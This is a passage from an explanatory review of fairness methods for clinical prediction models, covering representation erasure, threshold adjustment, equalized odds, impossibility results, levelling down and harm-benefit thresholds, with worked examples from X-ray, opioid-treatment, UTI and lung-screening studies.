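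Even on the X-rays, the strongest marginal erasure probably removed too much. At about half strength, the gap in error rates was 0.02 for edema and 0.01 for an enlarged heart, but at the strongest setting it was 0.05 for both. The class-conditional method, which aims at equal error rates, left a 5-point gap between the shares of men and women flagged for edema. Compared with that, the standard model's 15-point gap was too wide and marginal erasure's 1-point gap was too narrow.

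Calibration got worse as erasure got stronger. After the strongest marginal erasure, the model overstated women's risk of edema by 7 percentage points on average and understated men's by 3. The standard model's average was almost exactly right for women and only 1 point too low for men. A hospital that used the erased model to treat everyone above a fixed risk would therefore treat too many women and too few men. Class-conditional erasure also worsened calibration, but by less. It had smaller gaps in error rates than marginal erasure on six of the seven tasks, with little loss of accuracy, so there is little reason to use marginal erasure where prevalence differs between groups.

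### When prevalence changes

Marginal invariance can also fail without any change to the model. Suppose the model in the worked example is first used in a hospital where 20% of each group is ill. It flags 24% of each group, so marginal invariance holds. In a second hospital, where 30% of A and 10% of B are ill, the same model flags 31% of A and 17% of B. Sensitivity is still 80% and the false positive rate is still 10% in both groups, so class-conditional invariance still holds.

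Parikh and colleagues proved this in general and tested it by training on data with equal prevalence across groups, then widening the difference in the test data. The gap in the share flagged grew from 0.02 to 0.19 with marginal erasure, while the gap in error rates stayed small with class-conditional erasure, going from 0.05 to 0.03. The proof assumes that ill patients in each group look the same in the training and test data, and likewise healthy ones, so it would not cover a hospital whose patients arrive at a later stage of disease. There is some evidence for the broader claim that models that encode less group information tend to stay fairer at new hospitals.

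### Correcting the score instead of the representation

Two methods from 2026 leave group information in place and try to limit its effects. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) observe that standard training fits each group's predictions to the disease's prevalence in that group's training data. They studied X-rays in which 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and 75% of the others did not. A model trained on these images gives high scores to patients with drains and low scores to patients without.

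Their correction recalibrates each group to a common prevalence, π*. If π_g is the group's prevalence in the training data and r the model's score, the new score is

(π*/π_g) r / [(π*/π_g) r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π_g)) (1 − r)].

If prevalence is 75% among patients with a drain and 25% among those without, adjusting both groups to a common prevalence of 50% changes a score of 60% to 33% for a patient with a drain and 82% for a patient without one. The original score was weak evidence for the patient with a drain, because it was below that group's average, but strong evidence for the patient without one.

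For patients who did not fit the pattern (a collapsed lung without a drain, or a drain without a collapsed lung), this correction raised the AUROC from 0.23 to 0.73. The representation already contained signs of the disease, so the fault lay in the final step and erasure was unnecessary. For patients who fitted the pattern, the AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.73, because the model no longer used the drain as a clue. The test set had only 100 images, and another model had supplied most of the drain labels.

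A drain is a sign of treatment, so it is reasonable to ignore its link with the disease. The same correction would make no sense for sex in a breast cancer test, because prevalence really does differ between men and women. The correction also requires knowing each patient's group when the model is used.

Kina and Petersen offer a second version that needs each patient's group only during training and penalises differences in average score between groups among patients with the same label. When Parikh and colleagues tried a similar penalty on the Dutch data, the average scores became equal, but the gap in error rates rose from 0.055 to 0.081 at the strongest of the three settings they reported.

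### Reducing age shortcuts without erasing age

Age is a poor candidate for erasure because doctors use it in diagnosis. In *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) try to remove only the main trend linking age to a model's errors. After one pass through the training data, they measure the difference between each patient's predicted risk and label. On two chest X-ray tasks, they found the model made larger errors on ill patients who were younger and healthy patients who were older. Because it relied on age, it missed disease in younger patients and raised false alarms in older ones.

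They fit a straight line to the errors, separately for ill and healthy patients:

error ≈ α + β × age.

Training then adds a penalty on β², which pushes the line towards being flat. Patients far from the trend count for less, and the penalty weakens when ages in a batch vary little. The model can still use age in more complicated ways, such as by predicting a risk that rises only in middle age.

The table shows how much sensitivity and the false positive rate changed per decade of age, using the researchers' combined measure. In the shifted test, most training patients were younger and most test patients were older.

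| Task | Training | No age shift | Strongest age shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Standard | 32.2% | 32.3% |
| | Adversarial erasure of age | 21.7% | 32.2% |
| | Flattened age trend | 17.7% | 23.5% |
| Pleural effusion | Standard | 17.6% | 18.2% |
| | Adversarial erasure of age | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| | Flattened age trend | 7.5% | 8.8% |

Averaged over three levels of shift, the new method reduced the disparity by about 35% for enlarged hearts and 56% for effusions. AUROC fell by less than 0.004 on both tasks. Adversarial erasure helped when the ages matched but lost nearly all its benefit under the strongest shift.

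These figures depend on how accurate the labels are. The enlarged-heart images come from MIMIC, whose "no finding" labels were least accurate for patients over 80. If some older patients labelled healthy were ill, part of the trend that the method flattens comes from the model correctly detecting their disease.

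## Changing thresholds and scores after training

A hospital that buys its software usually can't retrain the model or see the training data. Its only option may be a post-hoc method, which adjusts the finished model's scores or thresholds.

### Separate thresholds and recalibration

The simplest method gives each group its own threshold. Suppose a model finds 80% of ill patients in group A and 70% in group B. The developer can lower B's threshold until sensitivity in B also reaches 80%. The model then meets equal opportunity, but it flags more of B's healthy patients, which raises B's false positive rate.

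Recalibration by group changes the scores themselves so that they match the rates of disease recorded in each group. A common version works with odds, the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease. For each group, the developer fits

log(new odds) = a + b × log(old odds).

If B's patients have twice the odds of disease that the model predicts at every score, the correction doubles their predicted odds. A score of 20% (odds of 0.25) becomes 33% (odds of 0.5), and a score of 11% becomes 20%. A clinic that treats everyone above 20% will then also treat B's patients whose original scores were between 11% and 20%. It could make the same decisions by keeping the old scores and lowering B's threshold to 11%.

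Recalibration is meant to ensure that patients at the same actual risk get the same treatment, but it usually leaves error rates unequal when the disease is more common in one group. Choosing thresholds to equalise sensitivity may mean treating one group at a lower risk than the other.

Changing thresholds or scores can leave some bias in place. Horsfall and colleagues describe a team that found ethnic bias in a program for detecting opioid misuse. The team tried race-specific thresholds and then recalibration by racial group, but these changes only partly reduced the inequities in referrals for treatment and education.

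### The equalized-odds procedure

Equalized odds is harder to reach because the false positive rates have to match too. For a model that gives only a yes or a no, the procedure of Hardt and colleagues has five steps:

1. Use labelled records to measure the model's sensitivity and false positive rate in each group.
2. Work out which pairs of rates each group could have if some of its flags changed at random. These pairs fill a four-sided area whose corners are flagging nobody, flagging everyone, the model's own rates, and the rates from reversing every flag.
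3. Keep only the pairs that every group can reach.
4. Decide how costly a missed case and a false alarm are, and pick the cheapest remaining pair.
5. For each new patient, look up the group and the model's flag, then keep or change the flag with the probability that produces the chosen rates.

A score gives the developer more choice. Plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold gives a ROC curve, and the AUROC is the area under it. If the groups' curves cross at a useful point, one fixed threshold per group is enough. Otherwise, a group with a better curve gets two thresholds. The model flags everyone above the upper threshold and nobody below the lower one, and a weighted coin flip decides for patients in between. If the curves are continuous, the developer can always achieve equal opportunity without the coin flip. Putzel and Lee (2022) extended the procedure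 to outcomes with more than two categories.

Suppose that groups A and B each have 200 ill and 800 healthy patients. The model's false positive rate is 10% in both groups, but its sensitivity is 80% in A and 70% in B. Group B cannot reach 80% without more false alarms, so the procedure lowers A's sensitivity to 70%. Using the flags alone, this equalises both rates with the least total harm, provided that a missed case is between about 0.6 and 12 times as harmful as a false alarm.

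Let p be the chance that a flagged patient in A ends up flagged, and q the chance that an unflagged one does. The two conditions are

0.8p + 0.2q = 0.7 (sensitivity)

0.1p + 0.9q = 0.1 (false positive rate),

which give p = 0.871 and q = 0.014. In practice, a program could keep the model's call for 85.7% of A's patients, clear 12.9% at random whatever the model predicted, and flag 1.4% at random.

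### Whether a clinic could defend the lottery

The table compares this lottery with lowering B's threshold, assuming that B reaches 80% sensitivity at a false positive rate of 20%.

| | Ill patients found in A | False alarms in A | Ill patients found in B | False alarms in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 160 | 80 | 140 | 80 |
| Lottery in A | 140 | 80 | 140 | 80 |
| Lower threshold in B | 160 | 80 | 160 | 160 |

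The lottery misses 20 more ill patients in A and detects no additional ill patients in B, which is levelling down. It also clears about ten healthy patients in A and flags about ten other healthy patients instead. Raising A's threshold until sensitivity fell to 70% would have spared some healthy patients a false alarm, but A's false positive rate would then have dropped below B's. The random flags keep A's rate at 10%.

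Hardt and colleagues defend equalized odds partly because of the incentives it creates. The overall result can be no better than the result for the worst-served group, so poor prediction harms the decision-maker, who then has a reason to collect better data on that group. This makes sense for a bank, which loses money when it predicts badly, but in a clinic most of the harm falls on the 20 patients whose disease goes unnoticed.

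A lottery is also unfair between individuals, as *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) shows with a lending example. White applicants with credit scores of 25 and 49.5 had the same 50% chance of a loan, although the first was 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Some Black applicants had a 97.2% chance, which no White applicant had. Small and colleagues replace the fixed chance with one that rises smoothly with the score, while keeping the groups' error rates equal. In a clinic, this would protect the patients at highest risk, but some ill patients would still lose their flags by chance.

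A related method, calibrated equalized odds, equalises one error rate while preserving calibration. It does this by replacing the scores of some randomly chosen patients with their group's average risk. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that even the researchers who analysed this method considered it unsatisfactory where the stakes are high, and that it could not meet the constraint in one of their tests.

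A doctor would probably struggle to justify the lottery to a patient whose flag it removed. Lowering B's threshold is much easier to defend. It finds 20 more ill patients and adds 80 false alarms, or four for each extra case, and the surgeons who use ADNEX at the 10% threshold accept up to nine. The clinic would have to give up equal false positive rates or settle for approximate equality. If it allowed a gap of five percentage points in each rate, and B could reach 75% sensitivity with a false positive rate of 14%, lowering B's threshold that far would be enough, and nobody in A would lose a flag.

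### The case for adjusting a finished model

Hospitals already turn scores into decisions with thresholds, for example when choosing whom to call after a missed appointment. Changing a threshold needs no new software, and anyone can read the rule and question it. Within each group, a new threshold or an ordinary recalibration also keeps patients in the same order, so that group's AUROC stays the same, but randomised methods don't preserve this order.

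The best evidence for post-hoc methods comes from Cruz and Hardt (2023), who trained 11,000 models on six datasets for *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They suspected that earlier comparisons had been unfair to post-hoc methods because researchers had often compared exact equality after training with only approximate equality from other methods, and because the other methods had sometimes started from better models.

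They dealt with the second problem by "unprocessing" each model trained with a fairness constraint, which meant resetting its group thresholds to maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. This showed how good the underlying scores were. They then picked the model with the most accurate unprocessed predictions and adjusted its thresholds to meet equalized odds at every tolerance, from exact equality upwards.

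On each dataset, this single adjusted model matched or beat all 1,000 models it was compared with, at every level of fairness. Those models covered 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. One of the stronger competitors, the reduction method that turns constraints into weights, took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

Hardt and colleagues proved that if a score equals each patient's true risk given the data, adjusting it afterwards gives the best possible predictor that satisfies equalized odds. An imperfect score may place a different share of patients above a threshold than the true risks would. If d is the largest such difference at any threshold, within any combination of group and label, and the loss from an error is at most 1, then the adjusted predictor's average loss is within 2√2 × d of the lowest possible under equalized odds. This guarantee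 is loose, since even a d of 0.05 allows an extra loss of 0.14.

Cruz and Hardt used only tabular data, mostly from the American census, with tasks such as predicting income or commuting time. Models trained on such data probably estimate the true risks closely. Whether the result holds for medical images is unknown, and the experiments don't show whether equal error rates are the right goal. Still, a hospital that wants equal error rates in a tabular model should try changing thresholds before anything more complicated.

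### Seven methods on health data

*Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare* (Dang, Campello and colleagues, 2025) tested seven post-hoc methods on eight tabular datasets. Four were medical, covering diabetes, heart disease, depression and medical spending, and four covered other subjects such as credit and criminal justice. Together they gave 17 pairs of dataset and patient attribute. The researchers applied each method to three types of model, including a neural network. They measured the gap in sensitivity between groups, and the average of that gap and the gap in false positive rate. They also used artificial data, varying the difficulty of the task and the disadvantaged group's share of the training data (from 10% to 90%).

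The table summarises the average results on real data.

| Method | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reject option classification | Decisions close to the threshold, in favour of the disadvantaged group | Considerably smaller gaps, almost no loss of performance |
| PSTA | The disadvantaged group's threshold, to match the whole population's sensitivity | Smaller gaps, little loss of performance |
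| GSTAR | Each group's threshold, based on estimated score distributions | Much smaller gaps, some loss of performance |
| Equalized-odds procedure | Flags, partly at random | Much smaller gaps, notable loss of performance |
| Calibrated equalized odds | Some patients' scores, replaced by a group average | Same gap in sensitivity, larger average gap |
| FACT | Flags, to reshape each group's pattern of errors | Larger gaps, marked loss of performance |
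| Multiaccuracy boost | Scores, by correcting systematic errors without using the group | Smaller gaps, severe loss of performance on medical data |

Reject option classification did well partly because it changes decisions only in uncertain cases. The online guide *Post-processing Algorithms* explains that the original idea was to send these cases to a different process, such as review by a human expert, instead of deciding them automatically. That version seems better suited to a clinic than a rule that reverses decisions based on the patient's group.

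Dang and colleagues also checked whether each method gave a better trade-off than a crude baseline that altered more and more of the model's predictions. On medical data with very uneven outcomes and a small disadvantaged group, the equalized-odds procedure and its calibrated version did especially well on this test, although neither had the best averages. GSTAR did poorly on these data, probably because it had too few patients to estimate the group's scores from. No method was best everywhere, so a hospital would have to test several on its own patients.

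Correcting one disparity also sometimes widened others. The researchers adjusted models for one attribute, such as sex, and measured the effect on others, such as race. Reject option classification increased the average error gap for the other attribute in 36% of cases, and PSTA did so in 18%. Suppose a developer lowers the threshold for women from 0.5 to 0.4. If White women have scores between 0.4 and 0.5 more often than other women, they gain more from the change, and the racial gap can grow. Wider gaps were more common in the medical datasets, where the attributes were more often negatively correlated. The equalized-odds procedure generally narrowed the other gaps but reduced performance more.

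### Predicting who stays in opioid treatment

Medication for opioid addiction works best when patients stay on it, and clinics can't offer intensive support to everyone. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* used 366,825 outpatient treatment episodes in the United States that ended between 2015 and 2019. The researchers trained four types of model to predict, from 25 facts recorded at admission, whether the patient would drop out early (54% of episodes) and whether treatment would last more than 180 days (39%).

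The models were not very accurate, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.69, and they wrongly predicted dropout much more often for Black patients than for White patients. The researchers compared separate thresholds with reweighing and with the reduction method, averaging over ten runs. The table shows the gap between Black and White patients in the false positive rate for dropout, in percentage points.

| Model | No mitigation | Separate thresholds | Reweighing | Reduction method |
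|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Random forest | 25.3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Gradient boosting | 26.8 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Neural network | 28.3 | 19.9 | 4.3 | Not tested |

For the first three models, thresholds narrowed the gap most, which fits the findings of Cruz and Hardt. The neural network was an exception. Thresholds left it with a racial gap of 20 points for dropout, and gaps of 15 points by race and 37 by age for long-term retention. The researchers suggest that the network's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a new threshold affects few patients. This can't be the whole explanation, because the full procedure can equalise error rates even for a model that outputs only yes or no. Dang and colleagues found no such problem with their neural networks, so the cause remains unclear.

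As the gaps narrowed, the false positive rate rose for some groups. The reported gaps and ratios imply that, among patients who did not drop out, the gradient boosting model originally flagged about 57% of Black patients and 30% of White patients. With separate thresholds, the rate was close to 38% for both. In some other comparisons, the false positive rate rose in both groups while the gap shrank.

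Whether this helps Black patients depends on what a flag leads to. If staff treat flagged patients as unreliable, fewer false alarms are a clear benefit. But in the study, flags are meant to prompt support such as counselling, transport and reminders. The original gradient boosting model flagged about 79% of Black patients who went on to drop out, compared with 56% of White patients. Raising the threshold for Black patients also removes flags from some who will drop out, and those patients may lose help they need. The discharge records can't show which effect would matter more.

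### What limits every post-hoc method

A post-hoc method uses only the score and the group, so it cannot add information that the model lacks. If ill and healthy patients in group B get the same scores, no threshold will separate them. Improving predictions for group B requires better data or a better model.

These methods also assume the recorded labels are correct, so missed diagnoses can distort their results, just as they can with a constraint applied during training. Even correct labels would not show why the groups' scores differ. Hardt and colleagues constructed one example in which the best score relies on group membership, and another in which it relies on a real risk factor that is more common in one group. The scores, labels and groups have the same joint distribution in both examples, so the procedure makes the same correction, even if people would consider only the first score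 unfair.

Most post-hoc methods require each patient's group to be known at the point of care. Staff may have recorded it wrongly or not at all, and Ahmed notes that misclassification in American health databases is most common for Asian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Hispanic patients. Suppose a lower threshold would raise group B's sensitivity from 70% to 80%, but a fifth of B's patients are recorded as group A. A's threshold is still applied to those patients, so B's sensitivity rises only to 78%.

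Each group also needs enough patients, especially ill ones. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) ignores the errors from estimating rates in a finite sample, as is usual in this field, but those errors can be large. If a hospital has records of only 50 ill patients in group B and the model found 70% of them, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. A gap of ten points between A and B might then be due to chance, and a threshold set to close it could create a real gap in the other direction. Splitting patients by race, sex and age together makes the samples even smaller.

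An adjustment can also go out of date. If a disease becomes twice as common in group B, rising from 10% to 20% of patients, but ill and healthy patients each look the same as before, a recalibrated score of 20% should now be 36%. Thresholds that equalise sensitivity and false positive rates still work after this kind of change, as does class-conditional erasure, but they may fail if patients also start to arrive at a different stage of disease. Keeping either kind of adjustment accurate requires recent, reliable labels from every group, which adds work to a method whose main attraction is that it takes little effort.

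## Conflicts between equal error rates, calibration and patient benefit

Two mathematical results show that the conflict between calibrated scores and equal error rates does not depend on the method used. Both arose from a dispute over COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, but the algebra applies equally to diagnosis.

### Two impossibility results

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied predictive parity, which requires the positive predictive value to be the same in every group. Let π be the share of a group that is ill, s the model's sensitivity, v its positive predictive value and f its false positive rate. In a group of N patients, the model flags Nπs ill patients. A share v of all flagged patients are ill, so it must also flag Nπs(1 − v)/v healthy ones. Dividing by the number of healthy patients, N(1 − π), gives

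f = [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − v) / v] × s.

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and sensitivity but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model produces no false positives in either group.

In the worked example, 30% of group A and 10% of group B are ill, and the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both. Its positive predictive value is 77% in A but 47% in B. To reach 77% in B with the same sensitivity, the model would need a false positive rate of 2.6% there. Healthy people in A would then be almost four times as likely as those in B to get a false alarm. If each false alarm led to a biopsy and five days of recovery, healthy people would lose an average of half a day in A and about an eighth of a day in B.

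Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Healthy patients have the same average score in both groups.
- Ill patients have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the disease is equally common in both groups or the model predicts perfectly. The proof is short. Calibrated scores add up to the number of ill patients, since a hundred people with a score of 20% include 20 who are ill. If x is the average score of healthy patients and y that of ill patients, then (1 − π)x + πy = π, or

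x = [π / (1 − π)] × (1 − y).

If x and y are the same in both groups but π differs, the equation holds only when y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal prevalence or nearly perfect prediction.

### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem specifies how large a gap must be. Suppose ill patients in the worked example have an average score of 60% in both groups. Calibration then requires healthy patients to average 17% in A and 4% in B. A better model that gives ill patients an average of 90% lowers those figures to 4% and 1%. The gap is also smaller when the groups have similar prevalence. If 11% of A and 10% of B were ill, equal sensitivity and predictive value would require false positive rates of, for example, 11.1% and 10%. If a vendor's model misses twice as many cases in one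 group, the vendor can't claim that the gap is mathematically unavoidable without showing that better data and better predictions couldn't reduce it.

These formulas use recorded prevalence, so missed diagnoses in one group can create a conflict that would not arise with correct labels. The results apply to any way of assigning risks, including a doctor's judgement, so a hospital does not avoid them by switching off the software.

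In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) found a way to keep both calibration and equal error rates. They require calibration for the score and equal error rates for the flags, which come from applying one threshold to everyone.

In the worked example, flagged patients can be given a score of 77% in A and 47% in B, and unflagged patients 9% in A and 2% in B. These scores match the actual rates of illness, so they are calibrated in both groups. A clinic that treats everyone above 20% will treat exactly the patients the model flagged, so the error rates stay equal. Both theorems still hold, because flagged patients have a different risk in each group and the average score of ill patients is 64% in A but 38% in B.

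The arrangement is possible only at some thresholds. Reich and Vijaykumar proved that, in every group, the share of flagged patients who are ill must be at least as high as the threshold, and the share of unflagged patients who are ill must be below it. In the example, any threshold from just above 9% to 47% works. At 50%, the clinic would treat nobody in group B, and at 5% it would treat everyone in group A.

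Equalizing error rates can also discard information about patients' risk. It usually requires changing some decisions that the best risk estimates would support, and a calibrated score can do this only by giving patients with different estimated risks the same score. For example, to lower sensitivity in A, a developer could give a few patients with a 40% risk the same score as many with a 2% risk. The shared score might be 8%, which is correct on average, but a doctor would see 8% for a patient whose risk is 40% according to the hospital's own data. Reich and Vijaykumar tested their method on COMPAS and on lending, where people do not rely on the score to learn about their health. Their more useful result for medicine is that better data widen the range of thresholds and error rates at which calibration and equal error rates are compatible.

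### Levelling down

Suppose a model finds 90% of the 200 ill patients in group A and 80% of the 200 in group B. Its developers can't improve it for B, so they lower its sensitivity in A to 80%. The model now meets equal opportunity but misses 20 more ill patients in A. If the number of false alarms stays the same, nobody is better off. This is levelling down, which means achieving equality by worsening results for some group and improving them for none. Randomly clearing flags under the equalized-odds procedure had the same effect.

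Few developers would deliberately narrow a gap in error rates by making performance worse, but they may do it without noticing. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested a range of fairness methods, including oversampling, adversarial training and fairness penalties, on CelebA, a large collection of face photographs. The task was to recognise attributes such as eyeglasses, and the groups were men and women. Averaged over 13 attributes, all the existing methods lowered accuracy for the worse-served group, usually while narrowing the gap in error rates. All but one also lowered sensitivity, which equal opportunity is supposed to protect.

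Their explanation is that a large network can fit almost every training label, so it makes hardly any errors in either group during training, and a constraint on unequal errors has almost nothing to correct. The gap in error rates appears only on new images. A method that never measures errors on new images can't shift those errors from one group to the other, but it can easily make the network worse for everyone. Worse models often look fairer; one that guesses at random, for example, has equal error rates in both groups.

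Zietlow and colleagues' own method creates artificial training images by blending similar real ones, and can favour whichever group has the lowest accuracy on images held back from training. With 10,000 training images, it raised the lower of the two sexes' accuracies from 85.7% to 85.9%, but widened the equal-opportunity gap from 23.2 to 25.0 percentage points. An auditor looking only at the gap would have rejected a slightly better model. In a second test, they used 160,000 images and split each sex by the correct answer, making four groups. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, but overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%, an ordinary trade-off between groups.

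Face images are a poor substitute for patient data, and the explanation assumes accurate labels, which hospitals seldom have. But fairness penalties had similar effects in the clinical benchmarks. Zietlow and colleagues advise developers to judge a model by its error in the group where it performs worst, and to collect more data from that group. Sensitivity alone is a poor measure for this, because a model that flags everyone reaches 100%.

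### Minimum standards and the egalitarian reply

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell made the ethical case against levelling down in 2023. They argue that researchers in fair machine learning rely on an oversimplified idea of equality and do not do the measurement, reporting or analysis that could justify making some people worse off. They propose "levelling up" through minimum rate constraints, which limit how much harm a system may do to each group.

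For example, a hospital might require a sensitivity of at least 85% in each group. The original model fails because it finds only 80% of ill patients in B. Lowering A's sensitivity to 80% would make it fail in both groups, so the developers have no reason to do it. The model has to find at least ten more ill patients in B, which the developers could perhaps achieve by lowering the threshold there or collecting better data.

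A floor must also cover false alarms, or developers could meet it by flagging almost everyone. It permits inequality above the minimum, so a model with sensitivities of 99% and 85% would pass. Someone also has to choose the minimum. If the test itself works poorly in B, it may be impossible for any model to reach 85%, and the hospital must then decide whether patients in B are better served by a weak model or by none. Even so, a floor seems a better default for clinical software than exact equality, because developers can't satisfy it by harming patients.

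The levelling-down objection in philosophy is that if equality has value in itself, blinding the sighted would be an improvement in at least one respect, because it would make them equal to the blind. Gustafsson (2020) points out in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality* that most egalitarians are pluralists who value people's wellbeing as well as equality. They can say that missing 20 more ill patients is better in one respect but much worse overall.

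Gustafsson argues that the objection still limits how much weight equality can have, given a certain way of measuring inequality. For example, if inequality is the sum of the gaps between every pair of people, and one person is better off than 1,000 others, taking one unit of wellbeing from that person removes 1,000 units of inequality. To avoid recommending this, a pluralist must give each unit of inequality less than a thousandth of the weight of a unit of wellbeing.

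*Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) goes further and rejects the pluralist reply as inadequate to the charge that egalitarians must sometimes recommend levelling down. But other egalitarians are willing to defend levelling down in particular cases. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Savulescu and Cameron supported locking down only the elderly, partly because they thought confining everyone would be levelling down. *Total lockdown and fairness towards the sufferer* (2024) replies that egalitarians have sound reasons to deny that levelling down is simply wrong.

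Egalitarians can also base their concern on how institutions treat people, not on the value of equal results. A hospital that knowingly uses a model with a sensitivity of 90% for group A and 80% for group B may wrong group B, even if it has no better model. This complaint is serious and could justify spending more on B than a simple count of cases would support. It is much harder to see how it could justify leaving 20 people in A undiagnosed. A patient in B whose cancer the model missed has good reason to want a better test but would gain little if the test became worse for A.

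### Choosing a threshold from harms and benefits

Error rates count a missed case or a false alarm without measuring how much harm it does. Under the decision-theoretic view, a clinic weighs the harms and benefits first and then sets the threshold to match. Suppose treating an ill patient does an amount of good b, and treating a healthy one does an amount of harm h. For a patient with risk r, the expected benefit of treatment is rb − (1 − r)h, which is positive when r is above

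t = h / (b + h).

If treating an ill patient does nine times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, the risk threshold for treatment, t, is 10%, which many surgeons use with ADNEX. If the predicted risks are accurate in each group and the harms and benefits are the same across groups, every patient above t can expect to gain from treatment and every patient below it to lose, so a single threshold is right for everyone.

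Net benefit measures how well a model does at a threshold. For N patients,

net benefit = (ill patients flagged / N) − (healthy patients flagged / N) × t / (1 − t).

The last factor converts false alarms into the same unit as detected cases. At a threshold of 10%, it is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one detected case. The table gives the net benefit in the worked example at that threshold, in detected cases per 1,000 patients.

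| Policy | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the patients the model flags | 232 | 70 |
| Treat everyone | 222 | 0 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |

Compared with the best policy that needs no model, the model adds only 10 cases per 1,000 in group A and 70 in group B. Group A's apparent gain from the model is more than three times as large as group B's because more of its members are ill and stand to benefit from any treatment. Comparing net benefit across groups therefore requires a baseline, and the sensible one is usually what patients would have received without the model.

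Levelling down is easy to spot using net benefit. If sensitivity falls in group A so that the model misses 20 more ill patients per 1,000, group A's net benefit drops by 20 per 1,000 and group B's does not change. But decisions assessed this way also need calibrated risk estimates, and some fairness adjustments worsened calibration in chest X-ray models.

The harms and benefits may also differ between groups. An hourly worker without sick pay loses more money from a day spent on a needless scan than a salaried worker does. A clinic can allow for this by raising the threshold for the hourly worker, or by keeping the threshold the same and paying for the lost day. The second seems fairer, because the first would give poorer patients less screening at the same risk.

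### A calculator for urinary infections

Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* that fairness in predictions and fairness in outcomes can diverge. They studied UTICalc, which estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in children aged 2 to 23 months with a fever. Children this young can't give a urine sample on request, so doctors have to collect one with a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The calculator recommends catheterization at a risk of 2% or more. A second model uses the urine results and recommends antibiotics at a risk of 5% or more.

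The first version, from 2018, used race as an input. A 2022 version replaced race with the child's history of urinary infections and how long the fever had lasted. On the test data, this reduced the gap in sensitivity between Black and other children from 0.44 to 0.14, a statistically significant improvement in equal opportunity.

Anderson and colleagues then built a decision tree that followed each child through the catheter, the urine test, the antibiotics and possible resistance to them. Each branch ends in a utility, a number for how good the outcome is. They prefer this method to net benefit, which adds up benefits and harms linearly and so can't represent a patient's aversion to risk. Average utility hardly changed between versions, going from 0.9504 to 0.9499. The difference between the racial groups shrank from 0.015 to 0.007, but not significantly (p = 0.44).

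The new version changed the advice for about a quarter of the children, although the overall catheter rate stayed about the same. Of 112 Black children, 27 were newly recommended for a catheter and 7 no longer were. Of 180 other children, 8 were newly recommended for one and 35 no longer were.

This supports the general argument that equalising sensitivity need not equalise outcomes, but it is weak evidence that outcomes stayed the same. The test set had only 292 children with complete data, and a non-significant result in such a small sample does not rule out a real change. The reported figures are also hard to reconcile, because the change in the racial difference was about three times its reported standard deviation, yet its p-value was 0.44.

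A bigger problem is that the study bases its utilities on medical bills, such as $900 for a basic emergency visit, $1,300 for a more complex one and about $24 for the catheter. A missed infection counts as the cost of a second visit and a $4 course of antibiotics. The utilities leave out the pain of the catheter and any lasting harm from a late diagnosis, which may matter more to parents than the bill. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that utilities are hard to measure and that people disagree about them, and their own example shows how much the choice of utilities matters.

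### Screening, where one group's gain need not cost another

In lung cancer screening, each person's decision can usually be made independently of other people's. A scan may find a cancer early, but it also takes time, causes worry and sometimes leads to a risky biopsy. Coots and colleagues treat the recommended threshold of 2% as the point where these burdens equal the benefits. They then calculate the thresholds each group would need under two popular fairness criteria.

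| Policy | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Same share of each group screened | 1.2% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 2% |
| Same share of cancers missed, about 15% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 2.1% |

Equalising the share of missed cancers means refusing a scan to a Black person with a risk of 2.2%, who could expect to benefit, and recommending one to a Hispanic person with a risk of 1.2%, who could expect a net harm. At the margin, there would be about 90 needless scans for each cancer found among Hispanic people, compared with about 42 among Black people. Refusing the Black patient a scan does not help the Hispanic patient. Equalising screening rates would have the same effect, and would raise the risk threshold for a scan most for the group with the highest risk.

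Coots and colleagues make a good case, but it relies on both the 2% threshold and the risk estimates being right. If the tool underestimates Hispanic patients' risk, their high rate of missed cancers is a sign of that error, and the remedy is to recalibrate the tool. Measuring benefit in years of life can also bring inequality back. Some screening models predict how many years a scan would add. Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to conditions such as income and where people live, so these models may predict a smaller benefit for them. A clinic that maximised years of life could then screen fewer Black patients because of the effects of poverty.

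Scans can also be scarce. Fewer than 20% of rural emergency departments in Canada have their own CT scanner, according to Gao and colleagues. When there is a waiting list, scanning one patient delays another's scan, so it is not enough to ask whether each patient would benefit.

### Kidneys, where it must

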